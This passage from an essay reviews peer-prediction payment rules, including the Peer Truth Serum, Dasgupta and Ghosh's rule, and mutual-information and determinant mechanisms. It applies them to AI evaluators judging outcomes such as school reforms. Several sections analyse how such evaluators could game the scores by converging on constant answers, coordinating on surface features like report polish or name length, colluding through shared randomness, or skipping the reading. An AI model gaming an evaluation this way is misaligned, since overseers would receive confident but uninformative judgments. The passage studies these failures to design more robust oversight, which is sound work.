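The Peer Truth Serum relaxes that last requirement. In *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic describe a scheme that pays only for agreement, as simple matching does, but pays more when the shared answer is rare. The organiser keeps a public tally of past reports, and a matching answer earns one divided by its share of the tally.

Suppose again that 90% of reforms of this kind succeed, and that honest evaluators have so far said "better" 74% of the time. A match on "better" earns 1/0.74, or 1.35, while a match on "not better" earns 1/0.26, or 3.85. An evaluator that sees "not better" has only a 38% chance of matching a peer on it, but expects 1.48 from reporting it honestly and 0.83 from conforming by saying "better". One that sees "better" expects 1.06 from honesty and 0.83 from lying. An evaluator that knows only the tally expects 1 from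 either answer, so the organiser can reduce that evaluator's expected payment to zero by subtracting 1 from every payment.

The organiser doesn't have to know how reliable the evaluators are, and they may differ in how strongly they react to the same evidence. But they must share a prior, and the tally must be close to it. Each observation must also raise the probability of the observed answer by a larger factor than that of any other answer. With two possible answers, this only requires that evaluators' observations be positively correlated.

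Faltings and colleagues also show that no scheme that collects only answers can make honesty an equilibrium for every prior. Consider an evaluator that starts out 50% sure that the reform worked and sees "better", and another that starts out 94% sure and sees "not better". Both end up 80% sure, and both expect a peer to say "better" with probability 0.68. If payment depends only on the reports, both expect the same payment for any given answer, so the scheme can't make one say "better" and the other "not better".

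When the tally is far from what evaluators believe, some of them will do better by lying, but only if they report an answer that the tally underrepresents. Faltings and colleagues call this "helpful" because it moves the tally towards the truth if the evaluators' beliefs are better than the tally. However, in one of the equilibria they describe, every evaluator reports the same underrepresented answer without looking at anything.

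A fixed constant answer earns less over time, since the reward for it falls as its share of the tally grows. But Faltings and colleagues assume that evaluators don't collude and that each takes part only once. Evaluators that met repeatedly could all say "better" in one round and "not better" in the next, which would keep each answer's share of the tally near 50% and give everyone about 2 points per round, compared with an average of 1.17 for honest evaluators in the example above. From 2013, other researchers addressed constant answers by comparing evaluators' reports across many questions at once.

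### What no payment rule can elicit

Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, found that a mechanism of this kind can have a truthful equilibrium only if each of an evaluator's possible signals implies something different about the other evaluators' signals. This condition is a slightly weaker form of Miller and colleagues' stochastic relevance.

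An example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose one evaluator can tell whether the town improved because of the reform or because a factory opened that year, and nothing its peers see depends on the difference. The evaluator expects the same reports from its peers in both cases, and payments depend only on reports, so its expected payment for any given report is the same too. It therefore has no reason to report the cause correctly, even though this could be the most useful thing anyone on the panel knows for judging the reform. The organiser could reward this knowledge only if at least one other evaluator could notice something related.

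If the organiser knows the joint probabilities of all the signals, the condition is also sufficient. The proof uses the 2005 method, except that each report becomes a forecast of all the other reports together. The signals don't have to be independent given the state of the world, so evaluators that share a source of error can still have a truthful equilibrium, but their truthful reports will include the shared errors.

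Zhang and Chen also offer a mechanism for an organiser who doesn't know the probabilities. With three evaluators A, B and C, everyone first reports a signal, then B sees A's report and predicts C's. A's and B's payments both depend partly on how accurate that prediction is, so A does better when B is well informed. Each evaluator takes each role in turn. The mechanism works for any number of possible answers, provided that the evaluators share a prior and that A's signal would still change the prediction of a peer who already has a signal. Zhang and Chen consider stochastic relevance itself a weak requirement that most real situations probably meet. They prove that a truthful equilibrium exists, but don't establish whether evaluators would choose it over the uninformative ones.

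### Trick or treat

According to Gao and colleagues, Miller and colleagues had expected honesty to be focal, meaning the option people settle on without discussing it, because raters rarely communicate and many have scruples about lying. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled test of this expectation, in which 1,988 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played 861 games.

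Players imagined that they were children out on Halloween. A computer picked one of two houses with equal probability. At house A, 20% of the candies were M&M's, and at house B, 70% were. The rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown then paid the players according to a table they could see. Gao and colleagues chose the story so that everyone would know the prior and the signal probabilities, as the theory requires. They also made clear that players could claim either candy. Before playing, everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules.

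The same three or four people played together for 20 rounds, or 30 in one treatment. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

The first two treatments compared each player with one random peer. In the first, a match on M&M's paid $1.50 and a match on gummy bears $1.20. In the second, both paid $1.50, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make it harder to coordinate on either. The third and fourth used groups of four and payments like those Jurca and Faltings proposed. In the third, it was not an equilibrium for all four players to make the same claim. In the fourth it was, but it paid each player $0.15, compared with an expected $0.50 for honesty. In the fifth treatment, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round.

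Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the sequence of candies and claims. A simpler count of which claims fitted which strategy gave almost the same results.

| Treatment | Expected pay if all are honest | Actual average pay | Games ending on a constant pattern | Games ending on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One peer, M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.13 | about 46% all M&M's | about 5% at most |
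| 2. One peer, equal pay | $0.98 | $1.05 | 36% all gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3. No unanimous equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.87 | under 5%, three against one | none |
| 4. Unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.57 | under 2% all M&M's | none |

In the fifth treatment, two thirds of the players told the truth in every round, although they had nothing to gain from it.

In the first treatment, the share of games in the all-M&M's equilibrium rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming M&M's along the way. Switching was common because of the payment table. If one of your two peers always claims M&M's, you earn more by claiming M&M's too, even if you are holding a gummy bear and the other peer is honest. In the second treatment, nearly all the players who gave up on honesty switched to claiming gummy bears. Gummy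 bears were slightly more common overall (55% of candies), and some players said afterwards that they chose them for this reason.

The redesigned payments in the third and fourth treatments prevented most groups from settling on a constant answer, but none of the groups settled on honesty. More than half of the players in the third treatment used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the table rewarded. Only 20% of players in the third treatment and 16% in the fourth were honest throughout.

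Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour. That was the case here, since players only had to look at their candy. The experiment didn't test whether such payments can get people to do work they would otherwise skip, which was half of what Miller and colleagues wanted them for. The difference in honesty between peer prediction and flat pay could also come partly from watching other people lie, because players in the fifth treatment, who received flat pay, were alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Because the groups stayed together, players could have been following strategies that make sense only in a repeated game. Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the groups between rounds in future work.

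Most groups of players in Gao's experiment didn't end up honest. They had to learn from each other, whereas the 27 people in Weaver and Prelec's trial learned from payments set by a mostly honest group.

Less artificial settings have given better results. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) ran an opinion-polling platform on which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) point to the ESP Game, in which two strangers label the same picture and score when their labels match. They note that it has been very successful in practice even though it doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. A constant answer may be harder to find when players can type any word than when they choose between two candies.

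### From repeated play to training

AI evaluators can reach the same tipping point as human players, because training that reinforces high-scoring reports also responds to what an evaluator's peers are currently reporting. On the school panel, if fewer than about a quarter of the peers say "better" without reading, honest reports still score higher on average and training should strengthen them. Above that share, training favours "better" whatever the archive contains, and each evaluator that switches to the constant answer makes it more rewarding for the others. This can happen without the evaluators planning it or communicating.

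The starting point therefore matters, and human players are a poor guide to where a language model would start. A third of the players in the first treatment claimed M&M's throughout, presumably because they had read the payment table. A language model that starts out mostly honest and doesn't know the scoring rule would find the constant answer only by chance, and would usually score lower when it gave it. But Gao's players had only 20 or 30 rounds to learn what paid, while a training run can include many thousands. Reading an archive also takes more computation than looking at a candy, so the constant answer has a further advantage if training penalises long answers.

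It also matters which evaluators are learning. In Gao's games everyone adapted at once. An organiser could instead train one evaluator against honest peers that are no longer being updated. Always saying "better" would then match only half the time and score −0.763, compared with −0.627 for honesty, and the peers would never drift towards the constant answer. At the opposite extreme, a developer could train copies of one model together on the panel's total score. This is the case of the single operator who controls every account, and training would optimise directly for the joint behaviour with the highest total. We can't learn much about this case from the third and fourth treatments, because their players had no way to assign roles. Copies trained on a shared total could learn the three-against-one pattern if their instructions differed at all.

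## Comparing reports across many questions, 2013–2021

On a single question, an organiser can't tell whether two evaluators agree because both read the archive or because both say "better" to everything. Over many questions the organiser can tell, because evaluators that say "better" to everything also agree when they are judging different towns. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two methods that don't require the organiser to know how the evaluators' signals are related. Prelec's method asks the evaluators for predictions. The other, which dates from 2013, gives each evaluator many questions of the same kind.

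### Subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, had in mind online workers who flag adult content and students who grade each other's homework in very large courses. Both can save effort by declaring everything fine without looking. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an evaluator earns a point if it agrees with a peer on a question they both answered. The organiser then picks two other questions, one for each of them, and subtracts a point if their answers to those two questions agree.

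Suppose the panel now judges many towns that adopted the same school reform, with the even prior and the 80% reliable signals used so far. Honest evaluators agree about the same town with probability 0.68 and about two different towns with probability 0.50, so each expects

0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18

points per question. If both always say "better", they get 1 − 1 = 0. If both toss coins, they get 0.50 − 0.50, which is also 0. An evaluator whose reports ignore the archive matches its peer equally often on the same town and on different ones, so it expects nothing whatever the peer does.

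The subtraction also rewards honest dissent. With the 90% prior, an evaluator that sees "not better" expects a peer to report "not better" with probability 0.38 for that town, compared with 0.26 for any other town. Each report counts once as a shared answer and once as a comparison, so the expected payment for honestly reporting "not better" is about 0.38 − 0.26 = +0.12. Conforming by reporting "better" earns 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12. However, the average payment for honesty falls from 0.18 to about 0.065, and it approaches zero as success becomes universal.

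Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that reading carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected score, as long as evaluators can't tell the questions apart before they work on them. Their method also removes the tipping point of simple matching. When a fraction *f* of the panel always says "better", an honest evaluator's expected score is 0.18(1 − *f*), while always saying "better" has an expected score of zero, so honesty scores higher for any *f* below 1. If reading took no effort, training that reinforces high-scoring reports would therefore favour honesty from almost any starting mix of evaluators.

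A panel on which nobody reads can still stay that way, because the first evaluator to read also earns zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that a few trusted evaluators who always report honestly are enough to remove this equilibrium, even if the organiser doesn't know who they are. But the incentive they create is weak when they are rare. If 5% of peers are honest, reading adds only 0.009 points per question before any scaling of the payments.

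*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a companion study that modelled learning with replicator dynamics, in which strategies with above-average rewards spread through a population. Honesty was much more stable in that model under mechanisms that reward it more than any other strategy. The study is closer to how training works than Gao's experiment is, but it is a simulation.

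### When there are more than two answers

With more than two answers, the same rule can reward evaluators for being vague. Suppose the school evaluators can choose between "much better", "somewhat better" and "no better", and that two honest evaluators produce each pair of answers with these probabilities:

| | Peer: much better | Peer: somewhat better | Peer: no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Much better** | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
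| **Somewhat better** | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| **No better** | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Honest evaluators match on the same town with probability 0.50 and on different towns with probability 0.34, so they score 0.16. If both say "much better" whenever they see any improvement, these probabilities become 0.76 and 0.58, and they score 0.18. Their score rises because "much better" and "somewhat better" occur together slightly more often than chance (0.13 rather than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), and the rule counts that pair as a disagreement.

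Shnayder and colleagues proved that the simple rule is safe when seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for a peer. This condition suits questions such as whether an animal in a photo swims, flies or walks. It rarely suits grades, since a two out of five from one grader makes a three from the next more likely. The researchers checked 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

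Their alternative, the correlated agreement mechanism, counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than they would by chance. In the example, "much better" and "somewhat better" now count as agreeing, so honest evaluators earn 0.18. Evaluators who blur the two also earn 0.18, so blurring no longer gives them an advantage.

Shnayder and colleagues call this weaker guarantee informed truthfulness. A mechanism is informed truthful if no combination of strategies scores higher than honesty, and if every combination in which some evaluator ignores its signals scores strictly lower. It is strongly truthful if honesty scores strictly higher than every other combination, except those in which all evaluators relabel their signals in the same way. They argue that the weaker property is enough in practice, because an evaluator that has already done the reading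 has no reason to distort what it found. On the school panel, the organiser would then have to trust evaluators to separate large improvements from small ones without a higher score for doing so.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), by Zheng, Yu and Chen, restates when the mechanism does reward every distinction. If the organiser makes a table marking whether each pair of answers is positively correlated, no two rows and no two columns may be identical. "Much better" and "somewhat better" fail this test because each is positively correlated with itself and the other but not with "no better", so their rows are identical. A five-point scale passes if each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours.

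The organiser needs to know which pairs are positively correlated, but not by how much. With many questions, it can estimate this from the reports, though the guarantee is then only approximate, as *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) used the mechanism as the basis of a payment scheme for federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

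### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck looked for the principle behind these rules and found it in information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another. For reports *X* and *Y*, it is the sum over all pairs of answers of

*P(x, y)* ln [*P(x, y)* / (*P(x)P(y)*)].

The fraction compares how often a pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the reports were unrelated. On the two-answer panel with the even prior, both evaluators say "better" about a town with probability 0.34, both say "not better" with probability 0.34, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.16. Unrelated reports would put 0.25 on each pair. The mutual information is therefore

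0.68 ln(0.34/0.25) + 0.32 ln(0.16/0.25) ≈ 0.066

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two evaluators who each said "better" half the time and always matched would score ln 2, or 0.693. If either one always says "better", the result is zero.

The same 0.066 appears in the older mechanisms. Under the logarithmic rule, honest peer prediction scored −0.627, which is 0.066 higher than the −0.693 a forecaster would score by always saying 50%. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that the expected gain in logarithmic score from seeing a signal always equals the mutual information. The serum fits the same framework. Honest evaluators average +0.13 on its information score, which is the mutual information between an answer and the state of the town (0.193) minus the 0.066 that a peer's answer already supplies.

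They propose paying each evaluator the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Under any strategy, an evaluator's report can depend only on its own signal and perhaps on some private randomness, such as a coin toss. By the data processing inequality, altering a signal without new information can't raise its mutual information with anything else, including the peer's reports, so an evaluator can't raise its payment by distorting its signal. For example, an evaluator that reports the opposite of its signal a quarter of the time matches an honest peer with probability 0.59 instead of 0.68, and its payment drops from 0.066 to 0.016.

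These steps do not require the peer to be honest. If the peer distorts its reports, the evaluator's payment falls, but the evaluator still earns the most by being honest. Kong and Schoenebeck call such a mechanism dominantly truthful, which is a stronger property than having a truthful equilibrium. Because the inequality applies to the peer's reports as well as the evaluator's, each also earns the most when everyone is honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is not dominantly truthful. Under their rule, an honest evaluator would earn −0.18 against a peer that always reports the opposite of its signal, and would do better to invert its own reports as well.

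Dominance covers only what an AI evaluator reports after reading, not whether it reads. If no peer has read the archive, an honest evaluator's reports are unrelated to theirs and earn nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck show that an evaluator will read only if it expects enough of its peers to do so, and that the number required rises with the effort of reading.

The first step also fails if evaluators can communicate or share a source of randomness. Two evaluators who worked from the same list of coin tosses would match on every town and score 0.693 each, ten times as much as honest ones, without opening the archive. The data processing inequality doesn't apply in that case, because each report carries information about the other that didn't come from a signal about the town.

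Mutual information is also hard to estimate in practice, because it depends on the probabilities and the organiser sees only a finite number of reports. The organiser can count how often each pair of answers occurs and put the frequencies into the formula, but the result is too high on average. With 20 questions, two evaluators tossing separate coins would appear to share about 0.025 nats, although they share none. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this by assuming infinitely many questions. Because of the logarithm in the formula, no calculation from a fixed number of reports gives the right mutual information on average for every set of probabilities.

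### A determinant in place of a logarithm

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, replaced mutual information with a quantity that a few questions can estimate without bias. It is the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which for two answers is the product of the two matching entries minus the product of the two mismatches. For the honest panel that is

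0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09.

If an evaluator always says "better", one row or column of the table contains only zeros, and the determinant is 0. Any other pair of unrelated reports also gives 0.

An evaluator can't increase the size of the determinant by distorting its signals. Distortion multiplies the determinant by the determinant of the distortion matrix, which always lies between −1 and 1. For example, reporting the opposite signal a quarter of the time gives a factor of 0.5, which reduces the determinant from 0.09 to 0.045. Only honest reporting and other strategies that relabel the answers one for one keep the full size.

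To compute the payment, the organiser splits the questions into two batches, tabulates how often each pair of answers occurs in each batch, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant, or 0.0081 here. Each batch needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, so the minimum is four questions for two answers and ten for a five-point scale. Two evaluators are enough. The organiser needs no prior knowledge, and the evaluators need no common prior as long as they all regard the questions as similar. That removes what Qiu and colleagues consider the largest obstacle to using peer prediction with language models.

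With only four questions, however, a single payment is too noisy to judge an evaluator by. Each batch then contributes 1, 0 or −1, and on the honest panel the product is 0 about 92% of the time, 1 about 5.6% and −1 about 2.4%. The average is still right, which is enough for the incentive argument if evaluators care only about averages.

Kong also considered using the payment only to compare evaluators. If the evaluators' errors are independent given the true answer, and at least three evaluators are informative, the gap between two evaluators' expected scores is proportional to the gap in how well their reports track the truth. For example, two evaluators that are right 80% and 70% of the time get 0.0081 and 0.0036 when scored against a peer that is right 80% of the time. They would get 0.0225 and 0.01 if scored against the true answers. The ratio is 2.25 in both cases because the peer's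 mistakes shrink both scores by the same factor. This result doesn't depend on incentives, so it would also apply to language models that hadn't been trained on the score or told about it.

But the comparison depends heavily on independent errors. For two evaluators that copy the same newspaper's mistakes, the determinant is 0.25 instead of 0.09, so they would appear far better than they are. The comparison also needs many questions. With 100 towns and one peer, the 80% evaluator's score has a standard deviation of about 0.004, roughly as large as the gap the organiser is trying to detect, though more peers would help somewhat.

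A follow-up, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021), looked for other measures that work with finitely many questions. Kong (2026) has since shown, in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, that when both evaluators choose from the same number of answers, every such measure must contain the squared determinant as a factor, and none works with fewer questions than the 2019 mechanism requires.

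The same proof shows that if one evaluator uses a five-point scale and its peer answers yes or no, the first evaluator's expected payment is zero under any rule of this kind. With three or more answers, the determinant is also zero whenever the pattern for one answer is a mixture of the patterns for the others, even if the reports are related. The three-answer table above is close to this case. Its determinant is about 0.0005, compared with a maximum of 0.037, so an evaluator would be paid almost the same for guessing as for reading. A school panel would probably do better with two clearly distinct answers than with a fine scale.

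### Honest up to a change of labels

The table shows what an evaluator expects under the three rules on the two-answer panel, when its peer follows the strategy described.

| What the two evaluators do | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Mutual information | Squared determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their signals | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.0081 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.0081 |
| One is honest, one reports the opposite | −0.18 | 0.066 | 0.0081 |
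| One is honest, one reports the opposite a quarter of the time | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.0020 |
| Either always says "better" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three rules, a panel that inverts every report still earns as much as an honest one, and this now holds for uneven priors as well as even ones. The organiser would learn which towns belong together but would mistake each of the two groups for the other.

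Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that no mechanism in a broad class can always score honesty strictly above a label swap by the whole panel, unless the organiser knows the prior. Their setting has a single question, but the same reasoning applies to many. If 90% of reforms succeed and the whole panel swaps its labels, its reports look exactly like those of an honest panel in a world where 10% succeed. To score honesty strictly higher in both worlds, the organiser would have to score mostly "success" reports above mostly "failure" reports, and also the reverse.

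Kong and Schoenebeck consider such swaps unnatural and risky, because everyone has to coordinate on the same one. Dasgupta and Ghosh agree, and add that swapping can lower an evaluator's reward if some of its peers always report honestly. That holds for their rule, as the third row of the table shows, but with mutual information or the determinant, an evaluator can invert all its reports on its own and lose nothing. Those two rules don't rely on honest peers, but they also can't correct a lone evaluator that has its labels backwards.

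Language models seem unlikely to swap "better" and "not better" deliberately, since they start training with the ordinary meanings of both. A mistaken swap is easier to imagine, such as when a model misreads which end of a scale means success. The organiser could catch either kind of swap by including a few towns where the answer is obvious.

Zheng, Yu and Chen study what an organiser can achieve with partial knowledge. In 2026, Kong summarised their impossibility results as geometric conditions on specified families of signal distributions, in contrast to bounds that must hold for every distribution. The two-answer panel shows how the family matters. If the organiser knows that evaluators' signals are positively correlated, it can reward agreement and make honesty strictly better than inverting. If it must also allow for evaluators with opposite tastes, whose honest reports tend to disagree,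 an honest evaluator in one case produces the same table as an inverting one in the other, so no payment can make honesty strictly better in both. Correlated agreement can provide strict incentives because it uses the signs of the correlations, while the determinant mechanism assumes nothing about them and so leaves honesty and inverting tied.

### How alike the questions have to be

All these mechanisms assume that an evaluator has the same expectations about every town until it receives its signal. The organiser also presents the questions in a random order, so evaluators can't agree to answer "better" on the odd-numbered ones.

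Without this assumption, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose half the towns are rich and half are poor, that the reform succeeded in 90% of the rich ones and 10% of the poor ones, and that everyone knows this. Honest evaluators still say "better" half the time overall, so honesty still earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. An evaluator that never opens the archive but says "better" for every rich town and "not better" for every poor one matches an honest peer 74% of the time, so it earns 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. Dissenters therefore have a reason to conform again. If both evaluators go by wealth, each earns 0.50. Wealth is here a surface signal, an easily observed feature that evaluators can agree on without judging the outcome.

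The organiser can fix this case by comparing rich towns only with rich towns and poor towns only with poor ones. Honest reports then score about 0.065 in each group, and reports based on wealth score zero. But the organiser has to know which features matter, and separating towns by each additional feature leaves fewer in each group. Hiding the features is difficult because material that shows whether a town governs itself well usually also shows whether it is rich.

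Similarity is also easier to defend for the people these mechanisms were first used with. A student grading anonymous answers to one homework problem knows little about each answer before reading it. A language model usually receives the question and all the evidence at once, and may already know a lot about the town from its training.

### Are there enough comparable outcomes?

School reforms suit these mechanisms because a country may have several hundred towns that adopted much the same reform, and AI evaluators could read all their archives, which would be too expensive with historians. But the theory requires the towns to be independent, and they aren't. If they all went through the same recession, or if one national newspaper covered them all, two hundred towns may provide no more separate evidence than a few dozen independent ones. Asking each model the same question about one town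 a thousand times doesn't help, because the mechanisms need answers about more towns.

Many societal outcomes have far fewer cases. Someone who wants to know whether a new constitution, a currency union or a nationwide ban on some technology left a country better governed may find ten precedents, in countries that differ in almost every respect. Ten is above Kong's minimum of four for a yes-or-no answer. But an evaluator would have quite different expectations about each country before studying it, so pooling the countries would reward the evaluator for reporting those expectations, as pooling rich and poor towns did.

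An organiser might instead break one large outcome into many smaller questions, such as whether the courts became more independent and whether ministries answered to parliament more often. These questions would not be similar, since success may be common on some measures and rare on others. Their answers also depend on the same events and often on the same sources, so an evaluator that misjudges the country as a whole will tend to get many of the questions wrong at once.

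The organiser could still use common cases to learn about the evaluators. If a model's reports on several hundred school reforms carry a lot of information about its peers' reports, the organiser has some reason to trust its report on a constitution. But the mechanisms don't guarantee that its skill will carry over, and a model that can tell which questions count towards its score has no incentive to be careful with the others. The organiser could create that incentive only by mixing the rare questions in with the common ones so that the model couldn't tell them apart, but a constitution is easy to distinguish from a school reform.

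## When evaluators agree on what is easiest to see, 2014–2018

The multi-question rules assume that an evaluator has only one thing to report about each town. But anyone who opens an archive learns many things, some of them without effort. Suppose every town that adopted the school reform published a final report, and half the reports are polished and half are rough. Polish is unrelated to whether the reform worked, and every evaluator can recognise it without error.

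Two evaluators could then answer "better" for every town with a polished report and "not better" for every other town. They always agree about the same town, and they agree about two different towns half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule each earns

1 − 0.50 = 0.50

points per question, compared with 0.18 for honest judgment. The other rules favour polish by even more.

| What the two evaluators report | Dasgupta and Ghosh | Mutual information | Squared determinant |
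|---|---|---|---|
| Their judgment of the reform | 0.18 | 0.066 | 0.0081 |
| Whether the report is polished | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.0625 |
| One reports judgment, the other polish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Polish is unrelated to the outcome, whereas wealth, the surface signal in the previous section, predicted it well. The panel's majority is therefore right half the time, however many evaluators vote. But an organiser who saw only the reports would think the evaluators never make a mistake.

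Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, since an evaluator that switches to reporting polish among honest peers expects a score of zero. But there is again a tipping point, which the multi-question rules had removed. If a fraction *f* of the panel reports polish, an honest evaluator expects 0.18(1 − *f*) and one that reports polish expects 0.50*f*. Reporting polish scores higher once *f* passes about 0.26, the same threshold as for constant answers under simple matching. With mutual information the threshold is about 0.09, and the effort of reading lowers both thresholds.

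### A different signal, not a garbled one

Kong and Schoenebeck argued for paying evaluators by mutual information because an evaluator can't then gain by distorting its signal. Their argument relies on the data processing inequality, which compares a signal *X* with an altered version *M(X)* and applies only if *M(X)* adds no information about the peer's report for someone who already knows *X*. An evaluator that inverts its judgment based on a private coin toss meets this condition, but one that reports polish doesn't, because its report would help predict the report of a peer that also reports polish, even for someone who already knew the evaluator's judgment of the town.

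The condition does hold if *X* stands for everything the evaluator saw, both its judgment and the polish. Two evaluators that reported both would share 0.066 + 0.693 = 0.759 nats, and neither could raise that by altering its reports. But the organiser accepts only "better" or "not better" for each town, and two evaluators share far more information if they both use that answer to report the polish than if they both use it to report their judgment.

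Kong and Schoenebeck also proved that an evaluator who makes no effort earns nothing under their framework. The proof assumes that an evaluator who makes no effort gets only a signal unrelated to anything the other evaluators see. That assumption fails when an evaluator can glance at a report's layout, because the other evaluators see the same layout.

### What agreement elicits

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, had already studied what people report when they are rewarded only for agreeing. Their example was the ESP Game, whose players had by then labelled more than a hundred million images. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

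Waggoner and Chen proved that such games elicit common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If both players can recognise a dog but only one can recognise a dachshund, then only "dog" is common knowledge. For any question the organiser asks, there is an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer their common knowledge supports, and either would lose by deviating.

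On the school panel, suppose 60% of reports are polished where the reform worked, compared with 40% elsewhere. Each evaluator's own judgment is private, but the polish is common knowledge. If both evaluators use only the polish, their best strategy is to answer "better" for the towns with polished reports. They would then always match and be right for 60% of the towns. If they reported their own judgments honestly, each would be right for 80% of the towns, but they would match only 68% of the time.

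They also proved that no mechanism can guarantee more than this without either verification or assumptions about who knows what. Their proof uses the same kind of case as Zhang and Chen's, in which one evaluator knows something that its peers' reports don't reflect. The multi-question rules guarantee more only under such assumptions, for example that evaluators' signals are positively correlated.

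Evaluators may not even reach the common-knowledge answer. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, retold here for the school panel, two evaluators each earn a point if they agree. The reform worked in 40% of towns. In 35% it failed in a way that only a careful reader notices, and in 25% it failed obviously. Evaluator A is careful and always knows the answer. B notices only the obvious failures, and in the other towns thinks "better" is slightly more likely (53%).

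If B reports honestly, it says "better" for every town except the obvious failures. When A detects that a reform failed, there is still a 58% chance that B says "better", so A gets the highest expected score by saying "better" too. Once A says "better" about every town, B should do the same, even where both can detect the failure. The panel then rates every reform "better", although 60% failed.

This doesn't happen when evaluators report a number and lose points for the squared distance between their numbers. The same chain of reasoning then converges on the average that common knowledge implies. In the example, both would put the chance of success at 40% for every town, which is correct on average but uses nothing that either of them read.

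### Two signals that look the same to the organiser

Gao, who had also led the candy experiment, worked with Wright and Leyton-Brown on *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), which showed how far the problem extends. The setting was peer grading, where a student can glance at an essay's length, formatting and grammar instead of reading it.

In their model, each evaluator can get two signals about each item. The high-quality signal depends on the item's real quality and takes effort to obtain. The low-quality signal takes no effort, and in the extreme case they analyse, it is unrelated to quality and identical for all evaluators, like the polish above. They consider mechanisms they call universal, which need no information about how the signals are distributed and work with any panel of three or more. Nearly every mechanism published by then is universal, including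 Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, correlated agreement and the robust Bayesian truth serum. The exceptions are the original peer-prediction method, which needs the prior, and Prelec's serum, which needs a very large panel.

Several of these mechanisms came with a proof that honesty is at least as rewarding for every evaluator as any other equilibrium, a property called Pareto dominance. Gao and colleagues proved that no universal mechanism has this property in every setting once there is a second signal and reading takes effort. Their proof uses a case where reports of either signal have the same statistics, for example when evaluators agree about some surface feature on 68% of towns and agree exactly as often in their honest judgments. The organiser can't tell which signal it is receiving, so it has to reward both equally, and evaluators that skip the reading do better because they save the effort.

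The theorem shows that every such mechanism fails in at least one setting, but a mechanism may work well in many others. Honest reports could still score higher if evaluators agreed less often about surface features than about the outcome. I would not count on that for a question as hard as whether a town governs itself better. Graders, for example, probably agree more about grammar than about the quality of an argument.

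A better objection is that evaluators would have to settle on the same feature without communicating. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) concede that a large class might not manage this, but point out that students who combine several superficial attributes could still arrive at similar estimates. Language models with similar training might do so even more reliably. The feature needn't be relevant to the question. Evaluators could apply a fixed rule to each item's name or description, such as answering "better" for every town whose name has an even number of letters, and they would still agree if the towns were shuffled.

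### Spot checks, with and without peers

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to compare a small random share of the reports with trusted ones, such as a teaching assistant's grades. The organiser could score the unchecked reports by peer prediction or pay a constant amount for them.

On the school panel, suppose the trusted evaluator is also right 80% of the time, and the organiser scores each checked report against it by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. An honest evaluator expects 0.18 points from a check and one that reports polish expects zero. Let the effort of reading be worth 0.018 points. With constant pay for unchecked reports, reading is worthwhile if

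0.18*p* − 0.018 ≥ 0,

where *p* is the probability of a check. Checking 10% of reports is enough, and because the peers don't matter, honesty is then the best strategy whatever they do.

Now suppose the organiser scores the other reports by the multi-question rule. An honest panel earns 0.18 − 0.018 = 0.162 per report, checked or not. A panel that reports polish earns nothing when checked and 0.50 otherwise. For honesty to pay at least as much, the organiser needs

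0.162 ≥ 0.50(1 − *p*),

or checks on about 68% of the reports. Even if reading took no effort, it would need 64%. Making the checks worth ten times as much reduces the two requirements to 1% and 16%, but the gap remains.

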